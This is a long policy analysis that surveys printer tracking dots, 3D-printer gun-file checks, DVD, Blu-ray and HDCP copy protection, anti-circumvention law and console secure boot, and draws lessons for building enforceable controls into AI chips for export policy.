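The most damaging objection is that a manufacturer can install a check but cannot ensure that it stays on the printer. Weinberg says that a few companies dominate the market for paper printers and discourage customers from modifying them. Desktop 3D printers, by contrast, grew out of open-source projects, in which anyone may read and change the software, and their owners expect to do so. Many people build a printer from parts. Once a skilled user has published software without the check, unskilled users can install it too, which is close to a class break. Bruce Schneier, who praised the banknote check in 2004, accepts the purpose of the New York proposal but not the method. In *3D Printer Surveillance*, he calls it "the same problem as DRM", referring to the digital rights management that restricts copying of films and music.

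California first proposed to punish people who removed the check. EFF objected that this would effectively criminalise open-source firmware. But the June text applied only to people who intended to make guns illegally or help others do so, and it told the standard-setters to consider designs compatible with open-source software. Developers might still reasonably have feared having to prove an innocent purpose. The legislature later dropped the offence.

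EFF's second concern is surveillance. A system that inspects every design for gun parts could later search for copyright infringement or political material, and a remote server could keep the designs it receives. Some manufacturers also have to work offline because their designs are sensitive. The laws do not order anyone to collect designs or report users, but New York's provisions do not forbid it either. They require a check of every file without specifying where it happens or who may keep a copy, so users' privacy depends on rules that officials have yet to write.

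Printer makers would have to develop or license a detector and keep it up to date. Small firms, unlike large ones, could not spread that expense over many machines, and EFF expects fewer competitors and more customers tied to one company's software and materials. New York's shared library would save makers the work of collecting gun designs, but they would still need software to recognise them. The long timetables also help, mainly by delaying the expense.

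The California committee thought courts were unlikely to strike down the bill under the constitutional right to bear arms, because the bill regulates machines rather than guns. It was less sure that the bill would survive a free speech challenge, since courts have disagreed about when computer code counts as speech.

### What a chip could recognise

An AI chip is in much the same position as a 3D printer. It receives long sequences of arithmetic, which are largely the same whether the model being trained is forbidden or permitted. Like a gun part, a forbidden model has no distinguishing mark that the hardware could check for.

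A chip or its supervisor can measure a job's size by how many operations it uses and how many chips work on it together. Size doesn't reveal purpose, but very large training runs are few enough that officials could investigate every one, even if nearly all proved innocent. Screening plastic parts by shape lacks this advantage, because officials could not investigate 10,000 hinges.

The alternative is to sign permitted jobs, so that a chip could refuse any large job without a valid signature, much as printers would have refused files from unapproved slicers under the Washington handshake. The chip would not need to recognise a dangerous run, but somebody would have to decide which runs to sign, and on what evidence.

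## Colour printers that mark every page

A colour laser printer that marks its output adds the same kind of mark to a forged banknote, a school newsletter and a birthday card, and somebody decides later which pages to investigate. Because the printer doesn't have to recognise what it is printing, this avoids the problem of telling a gun part from a hinge, but it makes everyone's pages traceable in order to catch a few people.

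### What the dots encode

The tiny yellow marks, known as tracking dots, often encode the time of printing as well as the printer's identity. They are nearly invisible on white paper but look black under blue light. The best-understood format comes from Xerox's DocuColor machines. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows that holds the date, the time and the printer's serial number. The grid measures half an inch by an inch, and the printer repeats it across the whole page, so a scrap may be enough to read it.

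Each column encodes a binary number, with a dot for 1 and an empty position for 0. A sample pattern that EFF published in 2005 also includes a check for misreading. Every column, and every row except the top one, contains an odd number of dots. If someone misses a single dot below the top row, one column and one row will have an even number, and the missing dot is where they cross.

The dots do not contain the owner's name, so investigators need other records to find the owner. In the 1990s police could scan a suspect note into an ordinary PC, and a program called BITMAP identified the manufacturer. *Tracking dots in printers* explains that each manufacturer had a designated contact who could then identify the individual machine. According to a Dutch news report from October 2004, which Indymedia UK (2005) reposted, police use the serial number to find the country and dealer that received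 the printer, then find the shop that sold it through the dealer. If the shop kept a customer database, it may have the buyer's name.

A serial number identifies a printer, but tracing the printer to a person depends on sales records, and even those may not show who printed a page. A shop may have no record of a cash sale, an owner may resell the printer, and a machine in a copy shop has hundreds of users. American officials face the same difficulty when they try to trace an AI chip through foreign resellers.

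### How makers and central banks set it up

Accounts differ on who proposed the marks. Xerox says it pioneered them in the mid-1980s to calm fears that people would counterfeit money on its colour copiers. FindLaw's *Printers and Privacy*, a legal column from 2005, instead describes a programme that the US Secret Service devised and asked makers to join. *Decoding Identifying Printer Information* (2007), a set of slides on EFF's research, suggests only that the Secret Service may have negotiated privately with makers as early as the 1980s. Both versions could be true if Xerox acted after officials had expressed alarm.

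The documents are clearer about the 1990s. In July 1995 A. Armand, who chaired the steering committee of the central banks' study group, wrote to Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve. The summary attached to his letter, which EFF later published, reported that the Japanese makers' trade association had "voluntarily developed" a system, already in operation, for tracing the copier used to make a forged note. The association's members made all the world's colour copiers at the time, so a single agreement could cover the market. Armand's letter does not mention dots, but a US Treasury official referred to an "Add-Dot tracing system" two years later. The CBCDG has denied developing the feature, and its denial is consistent with these documents, which attribute the engineering to the makers.

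Armand's summary also suggests why makers found marking easier to accept than some other measures. The central banks wanted copiers to recognise banknotes both by a printed mark and by special fibres in the paper, which the machine would detect with microwaves. The trade association resisted the fibres because its members had never used microwave technology in a copier. The central banks conceded that fitting both detectors would make copiers more expensive. Tracking dots need no detector, because a colour copier prints them with the yellow toner it already has.

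The central banks could also threaten legislation. Their committee thought that countries might eventually need laws to keep out copiers and scanners without adequate anti-counterfeiting systems, and it asked a small group of experts to study the legal issues. Governments could also use their purchasing power. The 2004 blog post *At CNN, "U.S. offers download of new $50 bill"* quotes a 1998 US government solicitation under which "any color printer must include a tracing system". Tracing was a fallback in case the printer's banknote recognition failed or somebody bypassed it.

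The scheme cost very little to run. In 1997 the trade association proposed charging each country ¥500,000 for a new version of the decoding software and ¥200,000 for each later upgrade. Its draft budget, among the records EFF obtained, came to ¥29 million over six years (roughly $240,000 at the time), assuming that 22 countries would pay at first and 30 eventually. Manufacturers identified individual machines free of charge, though evidently not always willingly. Minutes from June 1998, also obtained by EFF, include a reminder to central-bank delegates to report any manufacturer they had trouble getting information from.

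The association's draft rules were mostly about keeping the software secret. Only a country's central bank or police headquarters could request it, and each country would receive one master set. A named custodian had to promise to record all copies and keep them from criminals. The stated purpose was to trace counterfeit copies in support of criminal investigations, but the custodian did not have to promise to use the software only on forged money.

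### How the public found out

Tracking dots never interfere with a print job, so printer owners had no reason to look for them, whereas Photoshop's customers discovered the banknote check when the program refused to open a picture. The dots came to light through police work. In October 2004 Dutch journalists learned that the railway police were using them to trace printers while investigating a gang suspected of forging train tickets on a large scale. Ed Kraszewski, a spokesman for the national police agency, confirmed that his force used the method and said it had "proven to be successful in the past".

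Within days, members of the Dutch parliament demanded a list of the manufacturers involved and an explanation for the secrecy, according to *Secret code added to most colour prints* by EDRi, an association of European digital-rights groups. On 22 November, PC World brought the story to American readers in Tuohey (2004), *Government Uses Color Laser Printer Technology to Track Documents*, which reported that several companies quietly encoded a serial number on every page printed by their colour laser printers, and that the United States was among the governments using these numbers.

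EFF then asked its supporters to send in test pages, and volunteers compared the patterns. In October 2005, EFF announced in *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* that it had broken the DocuColor code, which Xerox had previously indicated only the Secret Service could read. Cheung reports in *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots* that the team photographed the dots with a $60 children's microscope, solved the pattern about a week after receiving the printouts, and spent less than $1,000 in all.

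This was a class break of the code's secrecy, because the solution works on every page from the same line of printers. Registers and custodians had protected the decoding software for years, but they could not protect a code that the machines printed on every sheet. Tracing continued after the break, and more people could do it.

Government records took much longer to obtain. In July 2005, EFF asked the Secret Service for its files, including contracts, correspondence and policy statements (EFF 2005). Two years later, EFF's researchers described the request as "mired in bureaucracy". EFF records that it eventually applied to ten federal agencies, and that the Treasury's Bureau of Engraving and Printing released documents in December 2008. Most of what outsiders know about the negotiations with Japanese makers comes from documents like these, which appeared some fifteen years after the scheme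 began.

### How many printers carry the dots

EFF's *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots*, which EFF no longer updates, covers well over a hundred models. Every Dell, Epson, Kyocera and Ricoh machine on it showed dots. Testers saw none on any of the Oki or Samsung models, or on most of Xerox's Phaser line. But a "no" on the list means only that nobody saw yellow dots, and the printer could still mark its pages in some other way. In 2015 EFF warned readers to assume that all modern colour lasers include some form of tracking, and offered to publish any manufacturer's denial. The only manufacturers' statements on the list, from Toshiba and Xerox, confirm the dots. EFF knows of no inkjet that deliberately encodes its serial number.

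*Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (Richter, Escher and colleagues, 2018), from the Technical University of Dresden, is the largest later survey of how printers mark their pages. It covered 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers. Sophos News (2018) reports that the survey found four separate pattern formats. There may be so few because a handful of companies make the print engines inside machines sold under many brand names, as EDRi pointed out in 2004.

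The university's announcement, *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018), reports that the marks appear on "almost all color prints" but does not give a percentage. A percentage from this sample would have been a poor guide to the printers on sale in 2018. Some of the prints came from a German research institute that had studied the dots in 2005, so the collection mixed old machines with newer ones.

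In 2018 the Dresden team also released software that defeats the known patterns, so the dots have since been of little use against anyone who knows to take precautions.

### From banknotes to tickets, documents and leaks

Police and central banks have called the tracing system a success. According to a 1998 summary of the study group's work, which EFF obtained, the system helped "a number of Police Forces around the world" to solve crimes or convict counterfeiters. In a 1997 document asking governments to pay for its decoding software, the makers' association wrote that the software had been shown to prevent banknote counterfeiting effectively. Neither document gives the number of cases, and Kraszewski would not describe the Dutch successes. The dots plausibly helped solve some crimes, particularly while nobody outside the scheme knew about them, but the public evidence consists of testimony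 from organisations that built or used the system.

European police expanded it anyway, as *Tracking dots in printers* describes using EU documents. In 2000 Europol, the EU's police agency, was working on a register of counterfeit money made on traceable copiers. By 2003 it had persuaded EU governments to fund a central database, which would also hold personal data about companies and people connected with its cases. The funding document described the technology so vaguely that ministers may not have understood what they were paying for. By 2009 Europol could decode the marks itself and was offering training. Its trainers also helped to teach Russian police.

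By 2007 Europol was handling more requests about documents than about forged euros. Some of those documents may well have been forgeries too, such as false identity papers, so the figure is not evidence that police were tracing political pamphlets. But within about fifteen years, a system justified by the need to protect banknotes was being used more for other purposes. There was no technical obstacle to this, because the printer puts the same code on every page. A check that recognises banknotes would have to be redesigned before it could block political leaflets, whereas tracing a leaflet requires only a request to the manufacturer.

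The best-known case is weaker evidence that the dots can expose a leaker than many people think. On 5 June 2017 the news site The Intercept published a scan of a classified US National Security Agency report about Russian hacking. The firm Errata Security used yellow dots in the scan to work out when the document was printed and on which machine. Many readers concluded that the dots had exposed the source, Reality Winner, who worked for an agency contractor. Sophos News wrote more cautiously that the pattern "may have been one of many clues".

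The FBI's affidavit describes different clues. The Intercept had shown a copy to the government before publication, and creases in the pages suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out of the building. The agency's records showed that six people had printed it. Of those six, Winner had emailed the site from a work computer. Agents arrested her on 3 June, two days before the public saw the scan. Investigators may have examined the dots on the earlier copy, but the affidavit does not mention them. Investigators hardly needed the dots, which could have led them to a shared office printer, because they had the names of the six people from the agency's logs.

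In January 2025, the dots helped settle a dispute over Pokémon cards that sellers had presented as prototypes from 1995 and 1996, and that a card-grading company had certified as authentic. Collectors examined the cards and found dots on many of them that gave a printing date in 2024. The company asked owners to send the cards back. The collectors were private citizens protecting themselves from fraud, and they needed only the date, with no help from the police or a printer manufacturer.

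### The dispute over privacy

Few critics objected to catching counterfeiters. In *Watermarks in Color Laserjet Printers*, Andrew Huang, who helped decode the DocuColor pattern, acknowledged that the marking had legitimate uses. His main complaint was that nobody had told the public. Banks and internet providers gave their customers privacy policies, he wrote, but he had never seen a printer manual that disclosed the marking. Xerox did put a notice in some of its documentation. In a German text for one DocuColor model, quoted in *Decoding Identifying Printer Information*, the company explained that the machine has a marking and banknote-recognition system to meet the demands of "numerous governments". That sentence did not disclose that every page carried the date and a serial number.

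The lack of legal limits worried EFF more. The Secret Service said it used the codes only in counterfeiting investigations. Peter Crean, a senior research fellow at Xerox, told EFF that the company considered each request separately and identified machines only when the document was suspected currency. EFF found this somewhat comforting if true, but no US law required either organisation to keep to its policy or allowed outsiders to check. Europol's requests show why that mattered, since a promise from the Secret Service and Xerox does not bind a European police agency or another manufacturer, even though they can all use the same marks.

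EFF lawyer Lee Tien compared today's anonymous pamphleteers with the Soviet dissidents who secretly circulated banned texts. The codes can threaten anonymity even if every manufacturer refuses to cooperate. EFF technologist Seth Schoen explained in Fox News' *Secret tracking codes found in laser printers* that anyone can compare a signed letter with an unsigned one to see whether they came from the same machine. A government that already has a dissident's signed letters can therefore link unsigned ones to the same printer without Xerox's customer list.

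Officials accepted some of these arguments without acting on them. EDRi's *EFF research into hidden codes colour prints* reports that the Dutch economics minister agreed that manufacturers should inform their customers but did not oblige them to. In 2007 a campaign called Seeing Yellow urged owners to complain to manufacturers. Dr. Dobb's quotes the campaign as calling the dots a "direct attack on the privacy" of people who own and use printers. That November, Satu Hassi, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, questioned the European Commission. The Commission replied in early 2008 that tracing people through their printed pages might violate their rights to privacy and data protection, but it did not follow this with a ban.

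The rules do not appear to have changed in 2025 or 2026. There is still no general duty to tell buyers about the dots, and no statute limits the use of the dots to counterfeiting cases.

### Why the dots survived the backlash

Most people did not care much. A 2005 newspaper column, *Privacy worries?*, said of the previous year's PC World report that "most of us ignored the news". Techdirt's *Should Printer Companies Tell You Your Printer Leaves Secret Identifying Info?* notes that the press rediscovers the dots every few years. By the time that article appeared, colour laser printers had become cheap enough for many people to own one. No sales figures isolate the effect of the revelations, so it is possible that some buyers stayed away, but there is no sign of a boycott large enough to make a manufacturer drop the marks.

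Printer owners had little reason to act against the dots. The dots did not slow printing, spoil pages or block lawful uses, whereas Photoshop's check blocked designers who had permission to reproduce banknotes. The harm was the risk of later misuse of the codes, mainly to whistle-blowers, dissidents and others with a special need for anonymity. Even the Winner case, which drew more attention to the dots than any campaign had, involved a secret document that the agency could trace by other means.

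An owner who objected had few alternatives. Switching brands might not help, because a few companies supplied the engines for many brands. EFF also could not guarantee that a printer without visible dots left no other mark. Manufacturers had no obvious reason to compete by offering an untraceable printer, since advertising one would have drawn the attention of the central banks and police forces that the industry had spent years reassuring.

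Secrecy mattered most at the beginning. If makers had announced the scheme in 1993, customers could have objected before the dots became standard, and legislators could have asked for limits on their use in exchange for accepting them. By 2004 the machines were in offices around the world, police forces depended on the system, and critics had to argue for removing it. Secrecy was an effective way to get a restriction adopted, but it is also a large part of why critics would not trust the Secret Service's assurances.

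Governments could not easily repeat this with AI chips. The buyers are mostly large companies with engineers who can examine the hardware, and some foreign governments have good reason to look for a hidden tracking function. If anyone found one, Chinese customers could switch to Huawei, whereas the owner of a colour laser printer in 2005 knew of no brand that was certain to leave no mark.

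## Copy protection on DVDs, Blu-ray discs and video cables

Film studios restricted copying openly, whereas printer makers hid the yellow dots. Anyone who bought a DVD player in 1997 soon found that it would play a film but not copy it, and some owners tried to get around the restriction. Enough of this happened in public to show how long each protection lasted and whether its designers could repair it.

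### Encrypted films and licensed keys

Studios encrypt a film before they press the disc, and a player needs secret keys to decrypt it. A licensing body set up by the industry supplies those keys only to manufacturers that sign a contract. The August 2000 ruling in *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*, from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, describes the terms for DVDs. Manufacturers had to meet strict security requirements and could not provide a digital output that customers might use for copying. Hundreds had signed, and they paid no royalty, only an administrative fee of one million yen (then about $9,200) for each category of product.

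Copy protection depends as much on the license contract as on encryption. A machine has to decrypt a film to show it, so only the maker's promise keeps the machine from saving a copy. In a case published by Leagle, the licensing body sued to enforce that promise against one of its licensees, Kaleidescape, which had developed a home system for watching films from DVDs.

Contracts work less well when customers dislike the restriction. DVDs carried region codes, meant to stop an American disc from playing on a European player. Anderson (2020), in the textbook chapter *Copyright and DRM*, recalls that buyers preferred players whose region check they could switch off. Every manufacturer therefore wanted to sell "the second most insecure player on the market", because the most insecure one would anger Hollywood. An AI chip maker whose customers resented a location check would have a similar incentive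 to build one that satisfied the rule but was no stronger than its competitors'.

### CSS on DVDs

The studios feared DVD because digital copies, unlike copies of videotape, don't lose quality with each generation. In 1996 they adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS), which the electronics companies Matsushita and Toshiba had proposed. Discs went on sale in early 1997. According to Anderson, the designers rushed and kept the key short enough to satisfy US export rules on encryption. By the time DVD was launched, specialists knew CSS was vulnerable.

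In autumn 1999 a fifteen-year-old Norwegian and two people he had met online released a program that unlocked DVDs, and hundreds of websites soon offered it. CSS had lasted about two and a half years. The studios could not repair this class break, because discs already sold could still be unlocked and new discs with stronger encryption would not have worked in existing players. More than five million American households owned a player by the following summer.

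The DVD market grew anyway. By August 2000 the studios had released over 4,000 films on DVD and were adding more than 40 new titles a month. DVDs already brought in about 35 per cent of Warner Brothers' home-video revenue. Anderson writes that some studios held out for a year or two, but that by 2008 Disney was making most of its money from DVD sales.

One reason is that copying films was still tedious. An unlocked film took up at least 4 gigabytes, and even a compressed copy could take six hours to send, although someone on a fast university network might send one in minutes. Slow connections protected films for a while, much as the work of printing and passing counterfeit notes protects currency, but connections became faster. Nobody knows how much more DVDs would have earned if CSS had held, so the growth in sales doesn't prove that copying was harmless. But the studios had feared that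 they could not sell films on disc without effective copy protection, and that turned out to be wrong.

### AACS and the race to revoke keys

The next generation of discs, HD DVD and Blu-ray, reached shops in 2006 with the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), whose designers expected players' keys to leak. If someone extracted a player's keys, the studios could encrypt new discs so that those keys no longer opened them. This method, called revocation, was soon tested in public.

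Keys for individual films appeared online around the start of 2007, and in February someone published a key taken from a player. According to TechNewsWorld, the licensing body blamed the players for the first leaks, which it said did "not represent an attack on the AACS system itself". That distinction was technically fair, but people could copy the films either way.

AACS LA, the licensing body, could have blacklisted the affected players immediately. *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007), a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that this would have stopped law-abiding customers from playing discs. Instead, AACS LA worked with software makers to offer new keys through an online update before the blacklist went out on new discs. The update was free, but TechRadar's *Spanner in works for Blu-ray, HD DVD hackers* reported that owners had to install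 it to keep playing films. EFF quoted the journalist Jon Healey, who called revocation "a blunt instrument" because it affected everyone with the same software, whether or not they had copied anything.

Revocation was also slow. The licence entitled player makers to ninety days' notice before their keys were blacklisted. The first discs with the blacklist were due in shops on 22 May 2007, about three months after the player key leaked. Customers who got them early confirmed that the old keys no longer worked. But on 17 May a company in Antigua updated its copying software to handle the new discs, apparently with a key from another player that nobody had known was compromised. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) pointed out that the next revocation would need another ninety days' notice. Even with a shorter notice period, pressing and shipping discs would take several weeks.

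The longer revocation takes, the less of the time new discs are protected. If revocation takes *R* days after a leak, and the next leak comes *L* days after the revocation, new discs are protected for a fraction *L* / (*R* + *L*) of the time. If *R* is 90 and *L* is 30, that fraction is a quarter. In May 2007 the next leak came before the revoking discs had officially gone on sale, so *L* was effectively zero. Revocation does not protect discs already sold, because nobody can re-encrypt them.

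When a later breach involved a hardware drive, a spokesman for the licensing body told reporters that each hardware player had its own keys, according to CDRinfo. This meant the body could revoke one player without affecting the others. It could not do this with software players, because every copy shared the same keys.

Most proposals for AI chips likewise give each chip its own device key, and a server that checks attestations could reject a leaked key within hours. But the pressure to protect honest owners would remain. Data centre operators would probably demand notice before anyone shut down their chips, and ninety days' notice could be long enough to finish a large training run.

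These discs declined for reasons other than copying. HD DVD lost to Blu-ray in 2008, and Anderson attributes the decline of both to broadband, which replaced discs for distributing films, and to cheap memory sticks, which replaced them for storage. Streaming also changed the security problem, because a subscription service can stop serving a customer who does not pay, while a studio loses control of a disc once it is sold.

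### HDCP on video cables

A disc player decrypts a film before sending it over a cable to the television. Intel developed High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) to protect the film on that cable. HDCP encrypts the signal and lets each device check that the other is licensed.

Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains that a central authority uses a single master key to generate a private key for every device. When someone connects a player to a television, each device combines its own private key with the other's public number. If both private keys came from the master key, the two calculations give the same secret, which the devices use to encrypt the picture. A device with an invented key gets a different secret and cannot communicate.

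On 14 September 2010 news outlets reported that someone had posted the HDCP master key online, and Intel confirmed two days later that it was genuine, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. HDCP had been in use for about a decade, and in 2001 researchers had predicted its total defeat. The authority could blacklist a stolen device key, but this could not repair the damage because anyone with the master key could generate as many new ones as they liked. The remedy was a new version with different cryptography, and studios came to require it for 4K films. Some early 4K televisions did not support it, so their owners could not watch those films at full resolution.

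The leak affected the market much less than the defeat of CSS had threatened to. In CBS News' *Intel: Leaked Copy Protection Code is Genuine*, Intel spokesman Tom Waldrop argued that a copying device would need its own chip, which would be difficult and costly to make, and that Intel could sue anyone who sold one. In *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, Schneier (2010) quoted a similar assessment, in which the expected danger was black-market hardware rather than a free program. Established manufacturers had good reason to keep paying for licences. Princeton CITP concluded that HDCP had been "less a security system than a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market".

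For AI chips, the closest equivalent to HDCP's master key is the private key a chip maker uses to sign firmware or certify its chips' identities. Giving each chip its own key does not help if the maker loses control of the private key, because all the chips' keys depend on it.

### Anti-circumvention law

The studios also had legal protection. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an anti-circumvention law, forbids bypassing a technical protection or distributing tools for doing so. Breaking it deliberately for profit carries a maximum penalty of a $500,000 fine or five years in prison for a first offence, and twice that for a repeat offence, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2002).

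In the first major test, *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*, eight studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine whose website offered the program that unlocked DVDs. The defendants argued that people needed such programs to make lawful use of films, and that computer code was protected speech. Judge Lewis Kaplan accepted that code is partly expressive but ruled that Congress could still regulate what it does. He banned the site from posting the program or linking to it, and an appeal court upheld the ban (Seltzer, 2005, *Internet Law 2005*).

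The ban did not remove the program from the internet. By July 2000 the defendants were linking to nearly 500 other sites that claimed to offer it, and Kaplan admitted that he had been troubled by the objection that a ban came too late. Opponents printed the code on T-shirts and put it into songs. Norwegian prosecutors charged the teenager who had helped write the program, but the courts acquitted him. The law was more useful against companies with assets and a reputation to lose, which could not openly sell a DVD copier in American shops. The law would probably work the same way for AI chips. American courts could stop a US company from selling a tool that disables a location check, but could do little about a smuggler's engineers in China.

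Section 1201 also restricts people with no interest in piracy, so Congress told the Librarian of Congress to consider exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Copyright Office. An exemption lets someone bypass a protection for a stated purpose, but it does not let anyone else supply the tools to do so, so it is most useful to people with technical skill. Since 2016, one exemption has covered good-faith security research on many consumer devices, and later rounds have widened it.

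Before that, researchers risked legal action by publishing their findings. In 2001 the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had found serious weaknesses in HDCP but would not publish them because he feared liability under American law. The same year, the recording industry warned the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten that he could face legal action if he presented a paper on music watermarks. He withdrew it and presented it months later, after a lawsuit. Another team did publish its analysis of HDCP in 2001, but manufacturers continued to install the system, so researchers' silence was not the only problem. Still, a government relying on a control in AI chips would want to hear about flaws before smugglers found them, and it would be unwise to frighten off the people most likely to report them.

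### A mandate from Congress and one from a regulator

Under Section 1201, manufacturers generally need not design their products to respond to any particular copy protection. Congress made an exception for analogue video recorders, which from 2000 had to respond to a copy-control signal that studios could add to tapes. The signal disrupted the recorder's automatic adjustment of picture strength and spoiled the copy. In return, Congress limited where studios could use the signal, so that people could still record ordinary free broadcasts.

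Anderson calls the underlying technology crude and easy to defeat, and the mandate arrived when DVDs were already replacing tape. The mandate's legal design was better than its engineering, because it specified exactly what manufacturers had to build and preserved a right that viewers cared about.

The broadcast flag came instead from a regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In 2003 the FCC ordered manufacturers to build digital television receivers that would detect a marker in broadcasts and restrict the redistribution of marked programmes. The rule was due to take effect in July 2005, but librarians and consumer groups challenged it, and a federal appeal court struck it down that May. The court held that Congress had given the FCC power over the transmission of broadcasts, but not over what a receiver does with a programme afterwards. Hollywood then asked Congress to give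 the FCC that power, but Congress did not.

The flag was technically simple, but its supporters lost before anyone had to bypass it. An agency that wants to put a control in AI chips could lose the same way if it relies on a law written for another purpose. The Chip Security Act would avoid this problem because Congress itself would require the check.

### Costs to lawful owners

The worst case for customers involved music CDs. In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold about two million discs with a protection program called XCP. Anderson writes that when a customer first put one in a Windows computer and accepted the licence agreement, the disc installed software that hid itself, monitored all use of the CD drive and prevented other programs from playing the music. The agreement did not mention that the software would hide itself. Malicious programs soon used XCP to conceal themselves, and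 Microsoft classified it as malware and removed it from customers' machines.

Sony BMG recalled the discs in November 2005. In a 2007 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, it agreed to pay customers up to $150 each for damage to their computers. Felten and his Princeton colleague J. Alex Halderman had discovered the problem about a month before it became public, but delayed disclosing it while they consulted lawyers about section 1201. The delay left people who had bought the music exposed for longer to software that pirated downloads didn't contain. In 2006 the Librarian of Congress granted an exemption for researchers investigating security flaws in protected CDs.

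Some owners of 4K Blu-ray discs lost the ability to play them on a PC because of a change in Intel's processors, not an attack. Playing the discs on a PC required a processor with Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which keep a protected area inside the chip where software can handle keys out of reach of the rest of the computer. Intel dropped SGX from its new desktop and laptop processors starting with the eleventh generation, which reached desktop buyers in 2021, but kept it in server chips. Customers who replaced their PC with one of these newer models could not play discs they had already paid for, even with the same drive and software. CyberLink, which makes playback software, advised customers to keep their older processors.

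Intel had no duty to support those discs for as long as people owned them. A regulator that tied a licence for AI chips to one supplier's security feature would run the same risk, so it should decide in advance what happens to working chips if the supplier withdraws the feature or goes out of business.

### What protection is worth, and for how long

Two studies measured how copy protection affected sales, and they appear to disagree. Laurina Zhang's *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (2018) examined what happened when the four largest record companies removed protection from their music downloads. The companies did this at different times between 2007 and 2009, so Zhang could compare albums that had lost protection with others that still had it. Across 5,864 albums by 634 artists, digital sales rose by about 10 per cent on average after the change. Sales of less popular albums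 rose by 30 per cent, while best-sellers showed no measurable gain.

Zhang's explanation is that sharing helps people discover music they would not otherwise have heard. Another factor is that most of these albums were already available on unprotected CDs, which anyone could copy. Protecting the downloads had therefore inconvenienced paying customers without stopping the supply of free copies.

William Volckmann's 2024 study in *Entertainment Computing* found the opposite effect in games. It examined Denuvo, a copy-protection program that publishers add to PC games. Unlike console games, PC games run on machines that the seller does not control. Volckmann studied 86 protected games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. Pirates defeated the protection early on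 some games, late on others, and not at all on some. Volckmann used these differences to estimate what each game would have earned if its protection had held.

Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that a game lost about 20 per cent of its revenue if its copy protection was cracked in the first week, and about 5 per cent if it was cracked after six weeks. For a game that would otherwise have earned $10 million, five or six extra weeks of protection were worth about $1.5 million. After twelve weeks, so few sales remained that a crack made almost no difference. heise's *Games: Copy protection for games does not have to last long* reports Volckmann's conclusion that publishers could then remove the protection with minimal losses and might win over customers who dislike it.

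These figures are estimates. Steam does not publish sales, so Volckmann inferred them from user reviews and player counts. Neither price nor user ratings predicted how quickly a game was cracked, which suggests that pirates did not skew the comparison by attacking the most popular games first. Every game in the sample had Denuvo, so the study cannot show how many customers refused to buy because of it. The result is still plausible because, until it was cracked, Denuvo closed off the only source of free copies in the weeks when most people buy a game.

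TechSpot called Denuvo's protection "essentially just a stopgap measure", and by 2026 it often failed to provide even a short delay. Van der Sar reports that earlier in the year pirates defeated protected games on the day of release (*Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*). Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, promised countermeasures, according to Tom's Hardware. In September the company sued an anonymous person under section 1201, as VGC also reported (*Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games*, 2026). One piracy group closed within weeks, but Tagliaferri found that pirates kept defeating the protection (*Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti*). By Volckmann's figures, protection that fails on the first day saves a publisher very little.

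AI chips lose their value much more slowly than new games. If a smuggled chip is useful for four years and its owner defeats the control after three months, the control covers only 6 per cent of the chip's working life. A short delay could still matter to a government trying to keep a lead in AI, because a competitor that starts using its chips three months late cannot recover that time. To protect more than the first few months, the maker would have to be able to repair the control after the sale.

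## Game consoles that run only approved software

Console makers can fix most flaws in their protection after the sale with new firmware. But they cannot change the first code a console runs, and all the other protection depends on that code. Makers have tried harder to defend the chip against its owner in consoles than in any other consumer device, so consoles provide the best public evidence of how long such a defence can last.

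Console makers such as Microsoft and Sony keep restricting software because the restrictions protect their income. They often sell the console below cost and recover the loss through royalties on games, as Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) explain in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on circuit boards. They earn no royalty on pirated copies. Slides about the first Xbox from CHES (2002), a conference on cryptographic hardware, list another worry, that people would turn a subsidised console into an ordinary PC. Cheating also drives away customers who pay for online play.

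### The chain of checks at start-up

When a modern console starts, its processor first runs the boot ROM, a small program that the manufacturer fixed in the chip at the factory. The boot ROM loads the next stage of firmware and checks its signature. If the signature is valid, that firmware starts and checks the operating system, which then checks each game. If an owner replaces the operating system, the firmware rejects the replacement. Someone who controls the boot ROM can make the console accept any software loaded after it.

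If hackers find a flaw in a later stage, the maker can send out a corrected version. Owners might then try to reinstall the old version, whose signature is still valid. To prevent this, the Xbox 360's processor had tiny fuses that permanently recorded updates, so the console would reject older firmware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes a similar combination of signatures and a version counter for AI chips.

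Manufacturers make the boot ROM unchangeable so that owners cannot rewrite it, but this also means that no update can repair a flaw in it. They can correct future chips, but every console already sold keeps the flaw. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that checks inside AI chips will have the same problem, and will "likely have irreparable design flaws" unless there is a major effort, perhaps including replacing millions of chips.

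### How long each console held

The table gives the time from each console's launch until outsiders publicly got past its checks on software. Someone may have done so earlier in private.

| Console | Launch | Public defeat | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | November 2001 | Mid-2002 | About half a year |
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | Spring 2006 | About half a year |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | August 2010 | Nearly 4 years |
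| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | Over 12 years |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | About 1 year |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | October 2022, older firmware only | Nearly 2 years |

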